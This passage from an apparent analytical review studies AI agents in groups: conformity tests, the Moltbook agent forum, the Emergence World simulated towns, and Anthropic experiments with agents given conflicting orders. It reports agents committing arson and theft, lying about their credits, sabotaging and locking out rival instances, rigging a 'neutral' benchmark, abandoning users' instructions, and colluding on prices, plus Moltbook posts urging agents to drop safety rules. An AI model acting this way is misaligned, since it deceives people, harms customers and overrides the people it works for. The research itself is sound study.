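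Ten of the 12 models followed participants labelled as their own family more than unlabelled participants, but the average increase was not statistically significant. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest Llama model tested. It followed unlabelled participants far more than the other models did, and followed participants less when they had any label. Excluding this model made the increase significant for all three kinds of group.

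The comparison with humans is harder to interpret. The models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, which would explain why labelling participants as human made little difference. The models may also have learned in training to take human views seriously. They still followed seven AI systems more often than seven humans. When one human gave the right answer against six AI systems, the models followed the AI systems 20% of the time, slightly more often than when all seven AI systems agreed.

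A tendency to copy the majority cannot explain these differences, because the answers and the number of participants were identical. Being labelled "blue" is also unrelated to accuracy. This is somewhat better evidence for identification than Chen's, but another explanation assumes less. Human writing is full of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders, so a model may have learned to connect a shared label with agreement without seeing itself as a member of the group. The study does not settle which explanation is right.

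As in the costless sharing task, the model faced no penalty for its choices. Reasoning before answering reduced the average gap between own-group and other-group majorities from 9.1 percentage points to 2.4, which was still statistically significant. Nobody has yet run this test with a penalty for wrong answers, and the models tested are all older than most of those Chen used.

Meaningful labels had larger effects. When the prompt gave the model no status of its own, it followed a wrong majority labelled as safety-audited or safety-aligned 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when the majority lacked that credential. An agent that falsely claimed such a credential might gain influence. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), which defined groups by similar personas, agents adopted wrong answers more often from agents that resembled them.

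### Do agents favour copies of their own model?

A model might recognise copies of itself even without a label. Language models used as judges tend to prefer text they wrote, which some researchers attribute to self-recognition and others to a preference for familiar wording. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested whether something similar happens in groups. The experiments mixed 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight families, with one model per family, so agents from the same family were identical copies.

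In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they voted to remove members until only a few were left. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. Agents gained nothing by supporting copies of themselves. The researchers looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes, and scored how closely the clusters matched the model families, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

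Without labels, the match between the agents' clusters and their true families was never above 0.08. When agents could see each other's true families, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.76. When the researchers gave every agent a false family label, the clusters followed the false labels much more closely than the true families. Colours had the same effect. Each model's own copies wrote text that was slightly more predictable to it, but this did not lead it to side with them.

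Agents in these games therefore treated copies of their own model differently only when a label identified them as copies, and they treated agents falsely labelled as copies the same way. All the models were fairly small, and a stronger model might be better at recognising its own writing.

The clusters may not reflect loyalty, either. In an election with no best candidate, agents need some way to narrow the choice, and they can use a visible label to do it. If each family settled on its own candidate, the group would split even if every agent was trying to help it agree. Whatever the motive, labels raised the average number of rounds needed across the cooperative tasks by 30% and lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping them available to the operator.

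## Moltbook: a social network for AI agents

Researchers set up every group described so far, choosing the members, writing the rules and deciding what the agents could say to one another. Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 with members from thousands of owners and no common task. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion, set up governments, issued currencies and called for the end of humanity. People were involved in much of this. The site also left a public record of millions of posts. Some researchers concluded from it that agents develop norms, and others that the society lacked substance.

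### How the site works

Moltbook copies the design of Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called "submolts", and other agents comment on the posts and vote them up or down. Humans can read everything but are not supposed to post.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant. An owner installs it and writes a file, SOUL.md, that gives the agent its personality. Moltbook provides another file, SKILL.md, which explains how to use the site and suggests things to post about, such as a task the agent has helped its owner with. OpenClaw then wakes the agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). Each time, the agent browses the site and decides whether to write anything.

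An owner could also tell the agent when to post and what to say. Anyone with an agent's access key could bypass the agent and post under its name. For the first few days, anyone could do this with any agent on the site, because Moltbook had left its database unsecured. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. The site shut down for about 44 hours at the start of February and reset all the keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

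Meta bought Moltbook in March on undisclosed terms and hired its two founders into its AI research division (Cyprus Mail, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted nearly 124,000 agents posting or commenting in the busiest week of the launch. By October that number had fallen by more than 90%, and only a few dozen new agents were joining each day. The remaining agents still produced about 10,000 posts a day.

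### The religion, the governments and the tokens

The religion was called Crustafarianism. A post on 29 January announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. The church soon had five tenets, a lobster god, and a doctrine that compared consciousness to moulting and treated backups of SOUL.md as a kind of afterlife. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found only 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its submolt, when the site had more than 27,000 active agents.

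Zhang and colleagues also report that agents developed governance within three to five days. Their evidence is a keyword search that found 99,952 mentions of governance in about 483,000 posts and comments. But a keyword count can't show that any agent obeyed a decision.

The tokens accounted for many more posts. Under a scheme called mbc-20, which imitates one built on Bitcoin, an agent creates or trades units of a token by posting a short line of code. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that such lines made up 57% of the posts they collected from the first month, and 96% of those from 9 February. Much of this was probably scripted. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that had posted the same token-creation message 2,411 times under 136 names.

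Some posts called for an end to humanity, but Zhang and colleagues counted 21 posts friendly to humans for every hostile one. The highest-scoring post was nevertheless called "NUCLEAR WAR", with 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in their data. Another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system to cast many votes at once, so a high score is poor evidence that many agents liked a post.

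### How much of it people wrote

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting, using only the times of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, whereas an owner may prompt it at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean, so a low score means regular posting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

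Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made the site famous and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in share of posts after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold |
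| "My human" | not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li takes the declines as further evidence of human prompting, since owners had to reconnect their agents before prompting them again. But the phrase "my human", which Li traces to the suggestions in SKILL.md, declined more than the religion did. Some of these themes may have declined because they were no longer novel.

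The timing test also has a problem that probably makes it overstate human influence. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and each time has a probability *p* of posting, with nobody prompting it. Its score will be about

$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

If the agent posts on one waking in ten, it scores 0.95, close to the human-influenced range. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its wakings. Even an agent that posted every four hours for two weeks would score about 1 if the 44-hour shutdown counted as one of the gaps between its posts. The test can also miss human influence, because an owner can dictate a post that goes out on schedule.

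Li mainly checks the method against the restart. Among agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which makes sense if attentive owners reconnected first. Yet Li also reports that regular agents' share peaked at 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to their resuming before the human operators did. The two explanations conflict, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 54.8%.

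The evidence about particular episodes is stronger. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* says that people exploiting the site's security holes staged its most famous post about a secret language. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single script. Zhang and colleagues found signs of common control, such as numbered names or duplicated text, in 13.7% of agents.

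De Marzo and colleagues point out that people could not have directed 4 million posts and 19 million comments one by one. That is right about ordinary traffic, although one person with a script can produce a great deal of it. But people could still have directed the famous posts, so those are not reliable evidence of what agents do when left alone.

Owners' standing instructions may have influenced posts less than one would expect. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts with the description on its profile. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of posts would pass if matched with a random agent's description, and 5.8% passed when matched with their own agent's description. However, the study used profiles rather than SOUL.md files, and posts containing only a line of token code would not resemble any description.

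### Six studies of one site

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined whether agents changed by taking part in the network. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked at how agents reacted to instructions from other agents.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Posts | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | launch period | 14,490 | 39,026 | Keywords in posts and replies |
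| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 27,269 | 137,485 | Keywords, and who replied to whom |
| Li | first two weeks | 55,932 | 226,938 | Timing of posts |
| Li and colleagues | launch to 8 February | 38,830 (posting) | 290,251 | Change in what agents wrote |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 | 1,044,201 | Templates, complaints, rewards, emotion |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | 184,909 | 4,189,979 | Statistics of activity and attention |

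The studies' results depend partly on which data each team excluded. Feng and colleagues report that 66% of posts got no comments, while Li and colleagues report that 81% got at least one. Li and colleagues had removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times and stopped collecting the day before the flood of token messages, which probably accounts for most of the difference. De Marzo and colleagues excluded fewer than 1% of posts because they were flooded by spam, but those posts held about half of all the comments the team had stored.

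The larger disagreement, over whether Moltbook's agents developed norms or only looked like a society, comes largely from treating three questions as one: whether agents influence each other, whether that influence lasts, and whether the forum's structure is stable. Agents can produce similar output without influencing each other, their influence can be brief, and a forum's structure can stay stable while its members come and go.

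### Output that looks like a society's

De Marzo, who also led the majority-following experiments, found that activity on Moltbook follows much the same statistical patterns as activity on human forums. A few posts attract huge discussions while most attract very little. The rate of new comments also falls as it does on Twitter, roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gains comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

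Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in how upvotes grow with comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets roughly ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many (upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79). De Marzo and colleagues found that none of the explanations they tested accounted for this, including downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes and contentious subjects. Discussions on Moltbook also get wider as they grow but hardly any deeper. In those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies is typically three.

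These regularities are real, but they are weak evidence of a society. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used simple models in which each agent copies whatever it is shown to reproduce similar patterns found among agents on a public wiki. A feed that puts popular posts at the top would push Moltbook's agents toward such patterns, whatever they thought of one another.

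Feng and colleagues looked for norms within communities. They grouped the posts in 189 submolts by similarity and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. In 69% of the submolts, at least one group did. The model's judgements were reliable for token messages, which a simple text search can identify. But a recurring format alone doesn't establish a norm. It may come from the submolt's subject, one operator's script or habits that the models share. The analysis doesn't show that any agent adopted a format because others used it.

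### Whether agents changed one another

Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they measured the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share would average about half if the most upvoted post fell at random. It averaged about 60% among the most popular agents and about 35% among those with few votes. But agents that keep posting have more time to collect votes, so persistence could lead to popularity rather than the other way around.

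In the same study, 71% of agents wrote posts that were less like their profiles after their greatest success than before it. But Feng and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that had no success, and their data show posts drifting away from profiles during an agent's first week anyway. Any agent that joined the token craze in February would also show such a drift.

Li and colleagues asked a similar question with a better control. They represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, so that the distance *d* between two posts is small when they are about similar things. They then divided each agent's posts into batches of ten. Let *h* be the average of the best-scoring posts in a batch, *l* the average of the worst-scoring, *c* the average of the whole batch and *n* the average of the next one. An agent's progress is

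$$[d(n,l) - d(c,l)] - [d(n,h) - d(c,h)]$$

A positive number means the agent's writing moved towards what had scored well and away from what had scored badly. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next.

Commenting on a post had no effect on what an agent wrote later either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later ones were no closer to that post than chance would predict. Agents also didn't drift towards the site's average.

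I find this more convincing than the evidence for reward sensitivity, but I have two reservations. The votes were so corrupt that an agent lost little by ignoring them. The method also tracks subject matter and wording, so it could miss an agent that learned a rule, such as never to post its access key, but kept writing about the same things.

The result is compatible with the conformity experiments, in which the model had the others' answers in its context when it chose. Li and colleagues tested whether an influence carries over into later posts, when the text that caused it may no longer be in context. So agents could be highly suggestible within a thread but unchanged a day later.

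Some evidence suggests that agents influence each other within threads. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, against 3.6% otherwise. When the first comment was hostile, the figure was 25.9%, against 11.1% otherwise. They call this contagion, as Le Bon would have, but Allport would have replied that a provocative post can provoke each reader separately. Most hostile comments got no reply, and most replies to the rest were neutral, so quarrels seldom escalated.

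### Rebukes for risky advice

Manik and Wang looked for agents policing each other. They flagged posts as "action-inducing" if they contained any term from a list that included "run", "must" and "how to". This flagged 18.4% of posts. They counted replies with phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. Such replies made up a larger share of replies to flagged posts than of replies to other posts. Insults were rare, and endorsements were more common than warnings overall.

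This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A recipe would count as action-inducing, and a reply that discusses the risks of some software would count as enforcement even if the agent replying agreed with the post. Posts with instructions are also more likely to be about software. Most importantly, a model trained to be cautious would probably warn against a dangerous command even if it had never encountered another agent. Showing the same posts to isolated instances would reveal how often they give such warnings without social contact, but Manik and Wang did not have that comparison. They also could not tell whether anyone had followed the instructions, or stopped following them after a warning.

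Zhang and colleagues examined replies to posts they classed as attacks, including appeals to agents to abandon their safety rules. About 7.5% of the replies were defensive and 4.9% went along with the attack. Apart from neutral replies, the most common reaction was to discuss the post as interesting philosophy (17%). If there was a norm against such appeals, most agents that replied did nothing to uphold it.

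The complaints about token spam are better evidence. In 160 submolts that had nothing to do with tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the spam, of which 305 were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had both received token messages and discussed them, and in half of the 60 that had discussed them without receiving any.

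So agents publicly objected to conduct that spoiled the forum for others, sometimes even when it hadn't affected their own community. Such objections are ordinarily a sign of a norm, but they don't meet the stricter criteria discussed earlier, because the offender has nothing at stake. A script that posts token codes loses nothing when an agent in another submolt calls it spam, so I would call this disapproval without enforcement. The agents may also have disapproved of spam before they joined Moltbook, since people have long complained about it on forums.

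### What was left when members stopped

Agents on Moltbook formed few lasting relationships. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that had interacted had done so in both directions. Feng and colleagues found 2.9% over a longer period, and Li found 1.1% using a somewhat different count. Li contrasts this with 20% to 30% in human social networks, although a forum where strangers comment on whatever comes up would presumably have a lower rate than a network of friends.

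Communities and leaders were short-lived too. 47% of submolts became inactive within an hour of being created. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents, and found that the top-ranked agents kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. The test was small, and people on a large forum might also disagree on an answer, but they would probably name real members.

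Many individual agents soon stopped posting. Of the 629 agents that Li had classed as autonomous in the early data, 474 posted nothing in the following days. Li suspects that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. Whether an agent stayed depended on its owner, who could disconnect it or fail to reconnect it after the keys changed.

The broad statistical patterns lasted much better. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from the middle of each month from February to August and found that attention faded in the same way each month, even though the weekly population had shrunk enormously. Since most of the early members had gone, the pattern probably comes more from the feed's design and habits the models share than from anything members passed on.

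Each agent keeps its own memory, but a newcomer could learn from old posts what earlier members had approved of or complained about. In practice, agents mostly saw new posts. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents came through recent posts with few upvotes. In Tarde's terms, the site was driven by fashion and had little custom. Agents shared an enormous record but had no particular reason to consult its older parts, because they had no common work that would go wrong if they didn't.

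Moltbook therefore survived as a website through a shutdown, a sale and the loss of most of its active members, and it kept its name, archive and way of posting. There is much less reason to think that it survived as a group. The most direct test would be whether agents that joined in the autumn still objected to token spam as those in February had, and whether they would have done so without the old complaints to read. Only one of these studies runs into the autumn, and it measured activity, not norms.

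## Emergence World: simulated towns run for fifteen days

Agents on Moltbook could post but had little to lose. A few research groups have instead put agents in simulated societies, where the agents meet the same neighbours every day and their actions change their surroundings. In Emergence World, which ran in the spring of 2026, an agent that ran out of energy died.

### Smallville and Minecraft

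In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents*, in which 25 agents lived in a small town called Smallville. Each agent kept a written record of what it observed. A program picked out the memories that mattered for each decision, and each agent's model periodically drew more general conclusions from its memories. The researchers gave one agent, a café owner, the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Within two simulated days about half the town had heard about it, and five of the 12 guests she invited turned up.

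The study showed that news can spread and agents can coordinate through ordinary conversation, but its value as evidence about societies is more open to dispute. In the main test, people judged how believable the agents were, and believable agents may still be a poor guide to what people would do. The researchers had also planted the idea of the party, and the model's training text already included thousands of descriptions of parties where guests were expected to come.

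Project Sid (2024), from the company Altera, put up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) lists specialised jobs, taxation and the spread of a religion among the project's results. But Altera had supplied the tax law and the religion's first priests, so in those two cases the agents followed and spread institutions they had not founded. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists emergence and self-organisation among the human concepts that need critical evaluation when applied to agents.

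Neither project compared societies built on different companies' models. Emergence World did.

### How the town works

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which the US company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. All five had the same roles, rules and starting conditions.

Each town has more than 40 places, and what an agent can do depends on where it is. It votes at the town hall, does research at the library and recharges its energy at home. Energy falls all the time, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also hit one another and burn buildings down.

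Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. At every turn the program builds a new prompt from these records, so an agent's continuity comes from a database rather than from one long-running instance.

Any agent at the town hall can propose a law, a new tool, a new resident or the removal of an existing one. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more. A separate administrator, also a language model, then carries out the decision.

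Akkil and colleagues state that the rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Their published prompts, constitution and tool descriptions warn against the first three but don't clearly ban deception or hoarding. Some of the warnings are also weak. Agents are instructed to keep up their "Influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to do it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One resident, Anchor, is called a conflict mediator but is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. Agents could report crimes at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that the reports had no effect.

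### Five towns, five outcomes

The crime totals that Fortune (2026) and other outlets published come from a company blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The paper's text gives totals only for the mixed town and the Claude town, which had no crimes. But its descriptions of the other three towns fit the company's figures. Some of the proposal counts in the table come from Gizmodo.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Alive at the end | Lasted | Government |
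|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 days | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour, 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days | 26 proposals with regular dissent, 12 new articles |
| Mixed | 352 (blog) or 237 (paper) | 3 | 15 days | most votes of any town, often near deadlock, 15 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | about 4 days | a few proposals, no new articles |
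| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | under 7 days | two proposals, no votes |

Grok and Gemini agents committed crimes at nearly the same rate, about 46 a day, but nobody died in the Gemini town, so crime alone probably doesn't explain the destruction of the Grok town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the published logs that the Grok agents appear to have died from lack of energy, some of them while they still had credits to recharge with. Arson may have contributed, since a fire keeps everyone out of a building for four hours and agents recharge at home. But the Grok agents' main failure seems to have been neglecting to keep themselves alive, as the peaceful GPT-5-mini agents also did.

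The crime counts are inconsistent. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arson, but its table for the mixed town also includes at least one act of intimidation. The project's description on GitHub, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, includes intimidation in the same measure. Flora, a resident of the mixed town, committed 28 arsons according to the table and 56 according to an appendix. The paper's total for this town differs from the blog post's by 115, with no explanation in either.

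According to the blog post, seven of the mixed town's ten residents had died, which may be why crime there levelled off. This explanation is simpler than the saturation or growing restraint that Akkil and colleagues suggest.

A count of crimes also leaves out dishonesty. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for deception in all 70,489 logged actions, then checked what it flagged against the towns' records. The Claude town, which had no crime, had the most confirmed cases of deception. In all 18, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it had some. The mixed town had 12 cases, the Gemini town 5 and the Grok town 4. A false plea to five neighbours counts as five cases, so the Claude town's 18 came from only a handful of episodes. The Claude agents also had far more time in which to lie than the Grok agents.

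### Claude agents among other models

Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's conduct depends on the norms of the agents around it as well as on its model. Their evidence comes from the mixed town, which had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents. The table shows the share of each model's actions that counted as crimes.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
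|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI's blog post presents Claude's change as a sign that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but the evidence is one episode. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down the library and the home of Kade, a Claude agent, twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. Those were the only three offences in 8,168 actions by Claude agents, and the threat would not count as a crime under the paper's own definition. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no offences.

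This looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a norm. If Kade had adopted its neighbours' standards, it would probably have robbed bystanders or set fires too. Kade complained about the fires in its threat, so it evidently still treated arson as wrong. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell from that town how Claude agents respond to arson. Floyd Allport would have said that the attack released a response Kade already had. A researcher could test this by putting the same history of fires in a single Claude instance's context and measuring how often it steals.

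Grok's tenfold drop is a better candidate for a group effect. Akkil and colleagues argue that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. But they compare all ten roles in the Grok town with the three that Grok agents had in the mixed town (scientist, engineer and intelligence specialist). Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer.

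Grok agents may also have behaved better because fewer of their neighbours hit back. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back at once. Theft and threats followed a little over an hour later. An agent that retaliates will commit more crimes among others that retaliate, even if no agent's standards change, so this would be an effect of the group but not a drift in norms. The early fighting also fits poorly with what the researchers told Live Science for *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

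### Models, roles or group dynamics

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, but their figures come from one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that a single run may not be typical. They rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs, because the original program is not public, and filled it with Grok agents. Five runs under the same rules produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes.

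With that much variation, one run per model can't show that one violent model is worse than another. The gap between Claude's zero and Gemini's 683 is harder to attribute to chance. But the rebuilt town is only a rough guide. It used a newer Grok model and ran for two or three simulated days, and its makers adjusted it until it resembled the violent original. They were also testing a safety protocol that two of them had designed.

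Roles mattered a great deal in the rebuilt town. Anchor alone committed 90% of the crimes in one set of runs and 86% in another, so one resident's instructions can evidently account for most of the violence in a society of ten. But the role's effect also depends on the model. Anchor committed no crimes when it ran on Claude in the original study and only three when it ran on Gemini in the mixed town.

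The choice of models also limits the comparison. Akkil and colleagues picked cheaper models, which they describe as matched by price tier, but Claude Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range, while GPT-5-mini is a cut-down version of OpenAI's main model. The Grok agents ran on a version without reasoning, which may have made them more impulsive. Emergence AI has announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, though these are also no longer the newest.

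The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since according to Verdict it builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. In its blog post, the company concludes that training alone cannot reliably constrain agents and that formally verified safety systems must become a foundation of autonomous AI. A town in which well-behaved models start to misbehave around badly behaved ones supports that conclusion. However, the company released its logs, which made it possible for others to check its account, and the paper warns against reading the results as causal claims about the models.

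The differences between the four single-model towns are probably due mainly to the models, since nothing else was meant to vary. The mixed town supports this, because each model largely behaved there as it had in its own town. Gemini agents committed 219 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, and Claude agents committed three. Interaction surely made some differences larger, as retaliation did among the Grok agents. But no agent was tested alone among scripted neighbours, so we can't tell how much the group added to what each model would have done anyway.

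### Laws, and a town with three residents left

The Claude town passed 12 measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. The voting procedure explains part of the town's 98% approval rate, which looks like extreme conformity, especially as the prompt includes a warning not to vote for everything. A proposal passes automatically once six agents support it, and the town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 each, so agents that would have voted against may often not have had the chance. Ten instances of one model might also approve the same text without influencing one another.

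Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles they added, so passing those articles does not show that they became norms. The strongest sign of an enforced norm is a vote to delete an agent. According to ThePrint, which relays a report in The Guardian, agents worried about the behaviour of Flora and Mira, who had set fire to the town hall and other buildings, and drafted an "agent removal act". Seventy per cent then voted to delete Mira. This was presumably in the mixed town, where those two committed 216 of the 237 crimes.

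Here the members objected to a breach and penalized an agent that had something to lose, which Moltbook's critics of token spam never did. But Mira voted for its own removal, describing this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", so the vote may have been as much a resignation as a punishment.

After the mixed town lost most of its members, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. They adopted a protocol for welcoming Lux and a law to restore the town's founding history. Kade and Lovely published a letter to Lux, and Lovely built a brick monument to the dead. These agents were acting as members of a town they expected to continue, although Lovely had been assigned from the start to preserve shared history and create traditions.

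The administrator marked the proposal for Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. None of the five towns gained a new resident, so nobody knows whether a newcomer would have kept the old laws. A newcomer could have read them, since the constitution and the residents' published writing were stored outside any one agent's memory.

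## Agents on one shared project: conflict and directed teams

The residents of Emergence World shared a town but had separate jobs. When agents work on a single program or proof, one agent's change can undo hours of another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how copies of its Claude models handled such projects, mostly with nobody in charge. Anthropic and the company Axiom Math have also run human-directed teams of agents on two very long mathematical proofs.

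### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the main experiment, three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each instance worked from its own computer, the program ran on a fourth, and no instance knew about the others at first. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

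Only one version could be in service, so an instance that installed its own version displaced another instance's. When their work vanished, all the models quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose, though a colleague with different orders could also have explained the loss. They began using increasingly aggressive methods to protect their own versions and sabotage the others'. They locked one another out, wrote programs that kept shutting down a rival's work, and disguised their own code as another instance's.

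The assumption was false at first, but the sabotage soon made it true. The three instances also shared weights, so they were likely to react to a setback in the same way, and each act of retaliation probably provoked another.

Some runs ended by force, when one agent took away the others' access, and some ended when all but one agent gave up. In other runs the agents agreed on a truce, and in some they were still in conflict after four hours. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

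That last figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Mythos agents often locked the others out before restoring their access and reaching an agreement. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its willingness to cooperate, and that a more skilled model can use force sooner.

Truces became possible when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. It would then leave a note in the shared project, apologise, remove its harmful code, explain the conflict and ask a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 instance wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. The three agents had never agreed on any rules, so the standard behind such an apology probably came from training.

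In several Mythos 5 runs, though, the agents made a rule of their own. They agreed to hold a tournament, compare the three versions' performance, and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and Rust won. The other two kept to the rule and handed over the program, although this meant abandoning their users' instructions. No agent in the naming game had to give anything up to follow a rule. It is harder to say whether the agents treated the rule as binding, because nobody broke it. They also decided something among themselves that was for their users to decide.

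All three agents in each run were copies of one model. If an agent offers a truce, its copies are probably inclined to accept, so the near-universal truces among Mythos 5 agents may not carry over to groups of different models.

### When copies make the same move

Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would do many different things. In one experiment, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a program for drawing realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself.

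The 18 matching names fit Allport's account of crowds and need no social explanation. Starting from the same guess helps agents when the task rewards matching, as when they must settle on a common name, but hurts when the task rewards differing, as when they must divide up a search or a limited resource.

In one experiment, several agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all repeated their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Together they made the system nearly useless, though a single agent doing this would only have been a nuisance.

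In a pricing game, agents matched one another's prices, which helped them and would have harmed their customers. Between three and eight agents sold goods at the same cost to each, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

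Each seller kept to the agreed minimum because it expected the others to, which makes the minimum a convention. The matching that occurred without a communication channel is harder to interpret, because copies that reason alike might arrive at similar prices anyway. Agents can also act alike without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time and lowered their total reward.

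Copies are also less useful for checking one another's work than they appear. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss one in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Copies with different contexts presumably fall between these two cases.

### Searching, building and deciding together

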